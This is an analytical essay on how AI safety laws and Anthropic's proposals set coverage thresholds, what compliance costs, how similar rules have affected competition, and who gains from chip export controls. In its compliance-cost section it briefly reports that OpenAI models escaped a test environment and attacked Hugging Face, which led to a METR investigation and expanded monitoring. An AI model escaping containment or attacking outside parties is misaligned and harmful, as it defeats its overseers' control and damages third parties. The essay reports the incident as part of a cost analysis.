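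Whether a threshold is set at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP determines whether some large models are covered. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. If a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, and every parameter is active throughout, the total is 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. This is above the EU's higher threshold and the one Anthropic now proposes, but only about a quarter of the state laws' threshold.

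The penalties differ even more. Under *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act, which covers fines for providers of general-purpose models, a company with a turnover of $30 billion could be fined up to $900 million. In California, one violation could cost the same company at most $1 million.

### Applying the thresholds to particular companies

Most developers keep their training compute secret, so outsiders often have to guess whether a model meets the compute threshold, but they can establish a developer's revenue more easily.

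| Company | The three state laws | EU duties for systemic risk | Anthropic's June 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Full duties | Covered | Covered |
| OpenAI | Full duties | Covered | Covered |
| Google | Almost certainly full duties | Almost certainly covered | Almost certainly covered |
| Meta | Probably full duties; compute uncertain | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| xAI | Probably full duties; compute uncertain | Probably covered | Probably covered |
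| Mistral | Unclear | Covered above 10^25 FLOP, or if the Commission designates one of its models | Unclear |
| Alibaba | Revenue is high enough; compute is uncertain | Same as Mistral, if its models are on the EU market | Spending is probably high enough; compute is uncertain |
| Funded laboratory without revenue | Lighter duties, above 10^26 FLOP | Covered above 10^25 FLOP | Covered only if it also spends over $1 billion a year on AI research |
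| Ten-person startup building on Claude | Not covered | Normally not covered | Not covered |

Anthropic has published a compliance framework for SB 53, so it accepts that California's law applies to it. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* named Anthropic and OpenAI as companies the Illinois law would bind. Google does not publish its compute, but its best models almost certainly exceed the compute threshold that Anthropic's exceed. OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's two main American rivals, therefore face the same state duties as Anthropic. Both had already published voluntary safety frameworks. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that such frameworks had become an industry practice among the major developers, though not all reported consistently.

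Meta easily passes the revenue test. It refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, according to PPC Land, but the code is voluntary and the EU's AI Act still applies to Meta. Elon Musk's xAI passes the state revenue test however little it earns from AI, because SpaceX, which Musk also controls, counts as an affiliate. Anthropic's framework doesn't mention affiliates and counts only AI revenue, so xAI's coverage under it could depend on its research spending.

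That difference helps companies whose main business is not AI. A carmaker with $100 billion in sales that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP for its own use would be a large frontier developer under California's law. Under Anthropic's framework, it would have no duties unless it earned $500 million from AI or spent $1 billion on AI research.

Mistral, the French developer, is the hardest of the named companies to classify. The state laws apply to it only if one of its models exceeds 10^26 FLOP. It then has all the state duties if it earned more than $500 million in the previous year, and only the lighter ones if it earned less. In the EU, its revenue makes no difference. The Act presumes systemic risk if a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can designate a smaller one on other grounds.

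Kahn reported that Alibaba, a large Chinese developer, aims to increase its annual cloud and AI revenue fivefold to $100 billion, which implies current revenue of about $20 billion. That is enough to meet the state revenue test, though the combined figure doesn't show how much comes from AI. New York's law also requires that a model be developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

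The duties of a well-funded laboratory without revenue depend almost entirely on which test a law or proposal uses. New York's original law would have treated it as a large developer once it had spent $100 million on compute, but the 2026 amendment left it with only the lighter duties. The EU's rules cover it fully. Under Anthropic's framework, it would be exempt if it spent $900 million a year on AI research but would have the same duties as Google if it spent $1.1 billion.

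If Anthropic wants to prevent catastrophes, it has good reason to add a spending test, because a laboratory that sells nothing can still build a dangerous model. The test would also cover a potential competitor before it had any customers, so a wish to hinder competitors could explain it too. But a company trying to block new entrants would probably have chosen a threshold well below $1 billion.

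None of the three state laws covers a ten-person startup that builds an application on Claude. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York. This protects Anthropic's customers, as the commercial explanation predicts, but it is weak evidence of a strategy because any law about training frontier models would exempt companies that train none.

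The startup's position is slightly different if it downloads a very large model and trains it further. In California and New York, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 FLOP. Illinois left out that wording and covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". This is less explicit, but a court would probably read it the same way.

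In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says most fine-tuning stays below this threshold. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. In 2024 the Commission estimated that training such a model costs tens of millions of euros, so even a third of that would be a large sum for a ten-person company.

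European law can still apply to very small companies that train their own models. The Commission's guidelines give examples of models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, trained with 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Some of these fall above the threshold for a general-purpose model and some below it. A startup could train a model of that size and have to provide documentation under EU law. Neither the state laws nor Anthropic's June framework would require anything of it.

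### Amodei's claim about smaller competitors

In his August 2026 post, Amodei claimed that SB 53 and an earlier California bill, SB 1047, "completely exempt any company below a certain amount of revenue or model training costs". For SB 53 he gave the figure as $500 million. This is wrong for developers that train a model above 10^26 FLOP. Even with less than $500 million in revenue, they must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted these requirements soon after California passed the law.

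The error matters little in practice. SB 53's civil penalty applies only to large developers, as do the main penalties in New York and Illinois. A smaller frontier developer that fails to publish its report breaks the law without risking that penalty, though its employees could still sue if it retaliated against them. The reports it must publish are also short.

Few companies are likely to train a model with 10^26 FLOP while earning less than $500 million. Scaled up, the Commission's 2024 estimate implies that such a training run would have cost hundreds of millions of euros, and a company that spends this much on one model with so little revenue relies mostly on its investors' money. Nearly all startups fall outside the state laws because they never train a model that large, so the revenue exemption that Amodei emphasises excludes few additional companies. The exemption matters much more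 in Anthropic's June 2026 framework, which has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because many more companies can afford a training run of that size.

That framework also fits his description better than SB 53 does, because it has no lighter tier and a company below the revenue and spending thresholds would have no obligations. SB 1047, which Anthropic did not propose, used training cost instead of revenue. It covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Amodei recalled that Anthropic had been "ambivalent" about the bill and had objected to its lower threshold.

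Amodei also said that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies down. The transparency laws barely slow them, because a developer may publish its report when it releases the model, and the largest developers were already publishing similar documents. Anthropic presented this as an advantage in its 2025 proposal, saying the law would make existing practice permanent without hindering innovation.

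The June 2026 framework could greatly slow the developers it covers. If a developer failed to complete the required evaluations, or if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, the government could block it from releasing more covered models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the government could also restrict models already in use. Anthropic presents these powers as options and suggests limits on them, such as requiring the agency to go to court.

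The policy writer Dean Ball argues that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up (quoted in Willison, 2026). A frontier company that has to delay a release loses some of those months, and an exempt challenger could use the time to catch up. Amodei's claim is plausible on this point. But the framework requires only regular outside evaluation and does not specify that it must finish before each release, so there might be little or no delay.

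The word "smaller" is the weaker part of the claim, because a competitor with 1% of Anthropic's $81 billion run rate, or $810 million a year, would be above the revenue threshold in both the state laws and the framework. If it also passed the compute threshold, it would have to produce the same kinds of documents as Anthropic. Penalties under the framework would rise with revenue, but the other duties would be no lighter for a smaller company. The exemptions help startups but not middle-sized rivals, whose customers seem more likely to be considering Claude as an alternative.

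Any disadvantage to those rivals depends on costs that the texts leave open. Even the companies' shares of the regulators' expenses are uncertain, because New York and Illinois will divide these among large developers "pro rata" without defining the basis. Equal shares, unlike shares based on revenue, would burden the smallest covered companies most.

Amodei's other examples are even harder to check, because no statute contains them. He wrote that the testing Anthropic recommends to the White House and to CAISI, the federal body that evaluates AI models, would be more rigorous for frontier models than for models behind the frontier. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reported that he also supports a body like FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The effect of such a body on competition would depend on who ran it and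 which companies had to join.

### How well the exemptions would last

Under the June framework, only companies with $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending would have to pay for independent testing. Opponents often argue as though small companies had no exemption. For example, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* objects that only wealthy companies could afford the testing. The objection is stronger if the exemption might later disappear or fails to protect companies in practice.

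Successful startups will outgrow the exemption for smaller developers. A company that first earns $500 million in revenue in 2027 becomes a large developer in January 2028, because the state laws use revenue from the previous calendar year. Illinois then gives it 90 days to hire an auditor. Latham & Watkins advises developers near the thresholds to prepare well in advance, because all the extra duties take effect at once. Growth can also be very fast. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold in a year. By the time the duties apply, though, a company has half a billion dollars in revenue, and its investors should have anticipated them. Inflation will also gradually lower the states' fixed $500 million threshold in real terms, whereas Anthropic's framework would adjust its figure for inflation.

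Falling training costs will bring more companies over the compute thresholds. If a training run of 10^25 FLOP cost €50 million in 2024 and the price fell by 30% a year, the same run would cost €12 million by 2028. Many more companies could then afford it, and the EU would presume that each model trained with that much compute posed systemic risk. The revenue and spending tests in Anthropic's framework would still exempt most of these companies.

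If better training methods let developers build dangerous models with less compute, some of those models will fall below the thresholds. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation might then be necessary. In its June framework, Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might eventually make sense.

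Exemptions are easier to narrow in some jurisdictions than in others. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York's regulator can add reporting requirements by rule, but the definition of a large developer is set in the statute. The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold itself, according to its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Anthropic proposes that a government agency review at least once a year which companies are covered, but leaves unclear whether the agency could change the criteria without Congress.

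Anthropic has described the exemption in two different ways. The June framework exempts a company with low revenue and low spending, however dangerous its model is. In a July 2026 post about open-weight models, Anthropic instead based the exemption on the model's capability, calling for safety testing of "all sufficiently capable models" and for exempting less capable ones, "such as those from startups and academia". A startup that trained a very capable model cheaply would be exempt under the framework, but would have to pass a test before release under the July position.

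A company concerned about catastrophe would be expected to make this move towards a capability threshold. But such a threshold would also end a startup's exemption once its model became good enough to compete with Claude. Anthropic's promise to advantage smaller competitors would then hold only for those still well behind. If Congress takes up a capability threshold, Anthropic's position on who should pay for a startup's tests would be evidence of its motives. The framework already mentions government money and a common industry fund as ways to pay evaluators.

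Customers could demand that small developers meet requirements from which the law exempts them. A bank that receives an audit report from each large developer may expect one from a small developer too, and refuse to buy without it. The state laws neither require nor prevent this. Finding out how often it happens would require examining contracts and procurement rules. Public disclosure could, however, help small developers, who can copy the format of the frameworks that Anthropic and Google must publish.

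Foreign developers may ignore the rules. SB 53 does not distinguish between American and foreign companies, but only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and collecting $1 million from a company with no American assets would be difficult. Alibaba, which does business in many countries, has more to lose by ignoring them than a Chinese laboratory that releases its model as a free download and has no American office.

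Under EU rules, if a foreign developer keeps its model off the European market but a European company builds it into a product there, the foreign developer is normally still responsible. ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says that the European company takes on the duties instead if the developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU. This ensures that someone is still responsible, but it can be a small business that had no part in training the model.

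In the same July post, Anthropic accepted that American law cannot reach some models, and that testing would have to be global, with China's agreement, to be effective. Until testing is global, a testing law would bind Anthropic and its American rivals much more reliably than the Chinese developers whose cheap models compete with Claude. A company that chose its policies only to raise its rivals' costs would have little reason to want that law by itself, but it might want the law together with export controls, which restrict Chinese developers without needing their cooperation.

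## What compliance costs and how similar rules have affected competition

### The price of paperwork

A middle-sized rival would have almost the same legal duties as Anthropic, so the effect of those duties on competition depends largely on how much they cost to meet. Official analyses offer little help. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, gives no estimate of developers' costs. It covers only the state's own spending, which is about $2 million a year for eight staff and outside consultants at the Department of Justice, and $2.5 million to plan a public computing cluster.

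Congress has no cost estimate yet either. The pending FRONTIER Act would require independent audits under federal law and scale its requirements to the developer's size, according to the office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, one of its sponsors. The Congressional Budget Office must estimate the budget effects of nearly every bill that a full committee approves (CBO, 2026), but this bill first went to committees only in July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

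The closest thing to an official estimate concerns a rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden, which would have required developers of very large models to report to it every quarter. The department expected this to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across all the companies covered, which might number as many as 15. That is 333 hours each, according to Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. At $100.61 an hour, the rate for lawyers that California's economists used to estimate the cost of some privacy rules, each company would pay about $34,000 a year. Three industry groups objected that the department's figure was much too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500. That is about 20 times as much, and neither estimate came from a company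 that trains frontier models.

For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several chatbots to read New York's RAISE Act and estimate the hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At the same lawyer's rate, that is $108,000 to $283,000 in the first year and $28,000 to $161,000 in each later year. Chatbot guesses are weak evidence. Rinehart also opposed the bill and described it as requiring regular outside audits, which the final law does not require. But at $395 an hour, the highest rate in the earlier article, these estimates would still put the first-year cost at about $1.1 million at most.

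The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) is more systematic. The non-profit interviewed experts at AI companies and testing organisations, and used cost figures from other regulated industries such as carmaking. It assumed that each model would need five extra staff for at least three months, on San Francisco salaries, and that the model would fail its first outside evaluation and need a second. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, it estimated about €644,000 for internal tests, €410,000 for outside tests and €360,000 for documents and quality management. The total of €1.4 million is 0.07% of the roughly €2 billion it expected such a model to cost to build.

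At 10^24 FLOP, the total is about €824,000, or 1.34% of the investment. The larger model costs 33 times as much to build but only 1.7 times as much to keep compliant, so the burden is proportionally heavier for smaller developers. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, which gave it a reason to estimate low costs. Its estimate is also based on a European Parliament draft that predates the final Act and its code of practice. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* says there is no separate cost estimate for the code. An often-quoted German figure of about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year afterward is for "high-risk" systems, which a different part of the Act covers.

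### Audits, security and delay

Outside audits can cost much more than preparing documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for a system of independent audits, gives cost estimates "with very high uncertainty". An audit that lasts a few weeks and relies mostly on what the company says might cost $300,000 to $600,000. One that lasts several months, with auditors gathering their own evidence, might cost $1 million or more. Continuous access with specialised technical checks could cost several million dollars a year, and the most thorough version is not yet feasible. Illinois requires a yearly audit but not continuous monitoring, so the first two estimates are probably the better guide to the cost of complying with its law.

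Investigations after an accident add to these costs. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, then used an OpenAI model to read the records of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that this took six days instead of two and used about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI supplied free. The credits presumably cost OpenAI less than that, because they are valued at the price customers pay.

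OpenAI's own response to the attack was far more expensive. It extended its monitoring of models during training, testing and use, which adds roughly 20% to the cost of the monitored computing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI did not disclose how much of its computing this covers, so the total is unknown. At Anthropic, the filters that block help with biological weapons add up to close to 5% of the cost of running some models, Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Both companies took on these costs voluntarily, and no state law requires either measure.

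None of these estimates includes the cost of protecting a model from theft, which Anthropic's June 2026 framework would require. That could easily be the largest fixed cost, since a small developer's model needs much the same defences as a large developer's. Audits also carry a risk beyond their fees. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that NetChoice, an industry group, objected that the FRONTIER Act's audits could endanger trade secrets.

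A delayed release could cost more than all other compliance costs combined. Anthropic's run rate in August 2026 was $65 billion, according to Kahn, or $1.25 billion a week. If a new model would raise sales by 10% (an invented figure), holding it back for four weeks would cost Anthropic about $500 million in revenue. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would lose $3.8 million, the same share of its sales.

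Monitoring, filters and delays cost more as a company grows, so they do not favour large developers in the way that paperwork does. A long delay could still be more dangerous for a small company with only one product and little cash. The testing queues that Sacks predicts are therefore a more serious concern for competition than the price of the tests. This concern applies only if a law makes developers wait for approval, and the three state laws don't.

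### The cost as a share of revenue

Suppose a law costs every large developer $5 million a year. That is a generous estimate for the laws now in force, since it would roughly cover Rinehart's high estimate for the paperwork, a $1 million audit and The Future Society's full set of tests and documents for two large models. Suppose also that a stricter law, with a demanding security programme, costs $50 million a year. The table shows each cost as a share of revenue, with full duties starting above $500 million in revenue. The last row uses Anthropic's run rate in August 2026.

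| Annual revenue | Law costing $5 million | Law costing $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| $499 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $501 million | 1% | 10% |
| $5 billion | 0.1% | 1% |
| $65 billion | 0.008% | 0.08% |

A company just above the threshold pays about 130 times as large a share of its revenue as Anthropic does. Whether this hurts the company depends on its profit margin and growth rate. If it makes 40 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, it needs $12.5 million in new sales to cover the cost of the cheaper law. A company that doubles its revenue every year adds that much in about two weeks, and one growing by 20% a year does so in about seven weeks. Neither company has much reason to stay below the threshold.

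Paying for compliance with the stricter law would take $125 million in new sales, which the fast-growing company would add in four months and the slower one in about fifteen. If the company's overall profit is only 10% of revenue, complying would use up all of it in the first year. Some founders in that position would probably sell to a larger company, and some investors would decline to fund the next challenger.

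Compliance costs can be compared with the capital a company must raise to train frontier models, as well as with its revenue. The Future Society puts the cost of a 10^26 FLOP model at €2 billion, assuming the developer buys its chips outright, and $50 million is a little over 2% of that. The state laws cost a few million dollars a year, so they seem unlikely to keep any company from entering the frontier market. A law costing $50 million could matter to companies that have already entered and are trying to make a profit at a modest size.

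### Companies that already comply

Anthropic could gain from a law that costs little to comply with if it already did what the law required and its rivals did not. Some evidence supports this. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) singled out Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, as having already promised to commission outside reviews of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A year later, Illinois made very similar reviews compulsory.

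But Anthropic's largest rivals had much the same head start on published documents. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, told legislators that the bill's requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", according to the California Senate Rules Committee. Rinehart quotes Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, making a similar claim about that bill. Both wanted their bills to pass, so they had reason to play down the burden.

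But other evidence supports them. By September 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the EU's code of practice, while xAI had signed only its chapter on safety and security, according to the legal memo *AI Audits*. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). *AI Audits* argues that one set of documents, built to the EU's template, could satisfy several jurisdictions. New York also accepts the system cards or model cards that developers publish with their models, if these contain the required information, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

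So the transparency laws give Anthropic little or no cost advantage over its most important rivals, OpenAI and Google. Companies that became large without a serious safety framework have the most new work to do, but the expense hardly matters to any that are as rich as Meta.

Existing practice can even be a disadvantage. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a company that has made many specific promises has more ways to break the law than one that has made a few vague ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that companies' frameworks vary substantially in scope, thresholds and enforceability, and that outside checks on compliance remain limited. If Anthropic's framework is stricter than its competitors', the law restricts Anthropic more.

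The argument has more force for audits. Legislators removed a mandatory audit from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act before passing them, according to *AI Audits*, and Illinois then enacted one. A company that had already planned for outside reviews would find the Illinois law easier to meet. But at about $1 million a year, the advantage over OpenAI or Google would be trivial.

A law that required particular safeguards could give Anthropic a much larger advantage. Suppose Anthropic spends 5% of the cost of running a model on filters and a rival spends nothing. A law that made filters compulsory would raise the rival's marginal cost by about 5% and leave Anthropic's unchanged. Salop and Scheffman's model predicts the clearest gain in this situation. The state laws let each developer choose its own safeguards. Anthropic's June 2026 framework comes closer to requiring filters, because adding them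 would often be the obvious way for a developer to unblock a release.

Supporters of regulation want this effect. Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* argues that companies cut corners when competitors skip safety steps and reach the market first, and that common minimum standards relieve this pressure. If the safeguards work, the law removes a competitive disadvantage of being careful, and the careful company's gain is a by-product, but if they don't work, customers pay more for no benefit.

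### Evidence from other regulated industries

Kahn argues that regulation and competition often coexist. His examples are San Francisco's restaurants and the car industry, which is somewhat concentrated but, he thinks, not mainly because of regulation. He also repeats computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. These examples refute the idea that safety rules always end in monopoly, but they don't show how many restaurants or carmakers there would be without the rules. A restaurant also costs far less to open than a frontier laboratory.

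Economists have tried to measure that difference for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU data protection law that took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked which outside companies supplied more than 27,000 popular websites with technology such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement began, websites' use of these suppliers for visitors from the EU fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained market share, even though the law also applied to them.

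The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, although it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. The study is therefore weaker evidence of permanent harm than critics of regulation sometimes suggest. But the small suppliers lost business through their customers' choices, and an exemption in AI law wouldn't fully prevent that, since customers could still prefer suppliers with an audit report.

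Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found larger effects in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store because of the GDPR, and half as many new apps entered in the following quarters. Using an economic model, they estimated that the law reduced app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run. Nobody can predict which new apps will succeed, so when fewer are launched, users lose some that would have succeeded. The estimate doesn't include any gains in privacy.

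The same could be true of AI laboratories, but the costs fall on very different companies. The GDPR applies to organisations of almost any size, including a single programmer with a free app, who may quit rather than pay a few thousand euros for legal work. The state AI laws don't cover such a developer. The EU's AI Act is more like the GDPR because it has no revenue test and a much lower compute threshold. The app study is therefore weak evidence against SB 53, which doesn't cover the thousands of small entrants it would need to deter to have a similar effect.

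Research on laws that exempt small firms is more relevant here. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen studied France, where many labour laws apply only to firms with 50 or more employees. In records from 1995 to 2007, they found a cluster of firms just below the threshold and unusually few just above it. They estimated that the laws cost the firms they covered the same as a 2.3% tax on labour would. The exempt small firms gained, partly because the laws held down the wages they had to pay, while workers and large firms lost.

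French firms could avoid those laws by not hiring a fiftieth employee, and many had no plans to grow much further. A frontier developer with $499 million in revenue has investors who expect it to reach many billions, so it is unlikely to turn customers away to save $5 million. But the French result suggests that any harm from a more expensive law would fall on companies slightly above the threshold and those that decided not to cross it, while the smallest developers might benefit.

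## Who gains and loses from chip export controls

Chip export controls cost Anthropic almost nothing directly because it sells no chips, whereas testing and transparency laws would cost it something. The controls bind Nvidia, other chipmakers and the companies that run data centres, and the AI developers they hold back are Chinese. In Salop and Scheffman's inequality, Anthropic's own compliance cost is therefore close to zero, so it gains from any sales that move to it from Chinese developers. The number of sales depends on how much the controls slow those developers down, and every other American developer shares the benefit.

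### The rules since 2025

In March 2025, Jones reported in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* that Anthropic was asking the White House to tighten chip controls. The next month, Anthropic defended the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule sorted countries into tiers, according to *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, an essay from the think tank CSIS. It left a small group of close allies largely free to buy American AI chips, strictly limited sales to most other countries, and banned sales to China and Russia.

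In *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), Anthropic asked for the rule to lower the limit on chips that middle-tier buyers could get without a licence. McKay's *Anthropic Backs US AI Chip Export Controls with Key Recommendations* quotes another reason for Anthropic's support, which was that AI infrastructure would be built "in America by American firms". That is an argument about industrial advantage as well as security. The administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

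| Date | Measure | Effect on Chinese access to chips | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to May 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Would have tightened it worldwide; never enforced | Supported it and wanted it stricter |
| Autumn 2025 | GAIN AI Act | Would have put American buyers first; Congress left it out of that year's defence act | Supported |
| January 2026 | H200 rule | Loosened it | Opposed the sales |
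| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Tightened it | Had asked for limits on foreign data centres in May |
| Pending in December 2026 | AI Overwatch Act and MATCH Act | Would tighten it | Amodei endorsed both in June |

The H200 is an Nvidia chip from the Hopper generation, one behind the current Blackwell chips. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell it to "approved customers" in China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security then changed its licensing rules in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau had presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips, but it now decides case by case if the exporter certifies that the sale will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from American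 customers. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos that month, Amodei compared selling such chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

Sales started slowly. By May the US government had approved 272,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba (ServerNews, *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba*, 2026), but deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026). Beijing also limited imports. When ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August, they had to keep most of their allowance outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

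Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending 25 October, before it stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive at the time, gave no reason and said Nvidia had no plans for more shipments, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

The current law is stricter on the whole than it was at the start of 2026. Officials still refuse licences by default for chips better than the H200. Since 19 November, suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Until then, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they could not buy.

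The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H200 has about 15,800 units, so Chinese customers of one data centre, or of several linked ones, can share about 760 H200s before the rule applies. That is far too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

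The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore stock a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. That helps Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power. The rule also formally removes most of the old Diffusion Rule.

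Chris McGuire writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) that suppliers can still sell to Chinese companies' American affiliates without a licence. He expects Congress to pass three measures by the end of 2026. These include the AI Overwatch Act, which would write the ban on Blackwell sales to China into law for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would stop the Dutch company ASML from exporting an advanced type of chipmaking machine to China.

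The November rule did much of what Anthropic had asked for on foreign data centres, but this doesn't show that Anthropic caused it. Officials wrote the rule during a scandal about Nvidia chips reaching China, and many in Congress had wanted such a rule for years.

### Anthropic's argument for a two-year lead

Anthropic made its fullest case for the controls in *2028* (May 2026). The company expects "transformative" AI, comparable to a country of geniuses in a data centre, by 2028. It considers compute the most important input and thinks Chinese developers have the talent to match American ones but lack the chips. It says they have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models, and that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing those routes.

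Anthropic gives three reasons for wanting this lead. First, authoritarian governments need many people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI could do that work. Second, AI has military uses. If a Chinese developer had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview first, the Chinese Communist Party would have been the first to use it to find flaws in American infrastructure. Third, a close race would tempt companies on both sides to release models without proper testing. Anthropic notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025.

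Anthropic imagines two futures. In the first, China gets models comparable to the American ones of 2028 only in 2029 or 2030, and its companies win few customers outside a small group of autocracies. In the second, Chinese models are a few months behind, and Chinese data centres sell cheap, good-enough AI across much of the world. Anthropic recommends bringing about the first by closing loopholes in the export controls, spending more on enforcement, punishing distillation and promoting exports of American AI. That outcome would clearly be good for Anthropic's sales, although the company argues for it on behalf of democracies.

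Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied about two weeks later in the ChinAI newsletter essay *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He questions seven assumptions and compares Anthropic's confidence to religious dogma.

In January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic now says 2028. Ding objects, jokingly, that transformative AI is always two years away. The objection is weak, because a forecast that slips by a year or so can still be roughly right, and models improved very quickly in that time.

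Ding has more evidence on how slowly technologies spread. Anthropic says that a military could put a new AI capability into use within weeks. Ding's research on more than ten general-purpose technologies found that they took much longer to change economies and armed forces, and that electricity took decades to transform militaries. If AI takes ten years or more to have such effects, the controls' long-run drawbacks matter more, because China will have had time to build its own chip industry. One reader replied that Ding barely considers the chance that AI will speed up its own development. Ding's argument is also less convincing for cyberattacks, since a small team can use a new model to find software flaws without the military having to reorganise.

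Ding also doubts that China would overtake the United States in using AI even if its models were equally good. Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. The two futures also leave out the existing mixture of American and Chinese AI. For example, the American company Perplexity has offered its subscribers a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5. On Mythos, Ding concedes that Chinese rules might require a developer to tell the government about software flaws first, but finds the rules ambiguous.

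The last major objection is about safety. Ding is not convinced that a large American lead makes AI safer, and points out that tighter controls make it harder to cooperate with China on safety, which Anthropic says it wants to do. A lead would reduce the pressure from China, but Anthropic would still be racing OpenAI and Google, and the controls would not require any of the three companies to use the extra months for testing.

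Ding also mentions that many of the people best qualified to criticise Anthropic either hope to work there or already do, including former Biden officials who shaped AI policy. None of this shows that Anthropic is insincere. Motivated reasoning would produce a confident argument that ignores the best counterarguments and reaches a profitable conclusion, but true believers with no money at stake also write papers like that.

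### Whether the controls hold Chinese developers back

Anthropic's paper collects many of the relevant figures, but Anthropic chose them to support its case, and most of them measure chip supply more directly than the effect of the controls.

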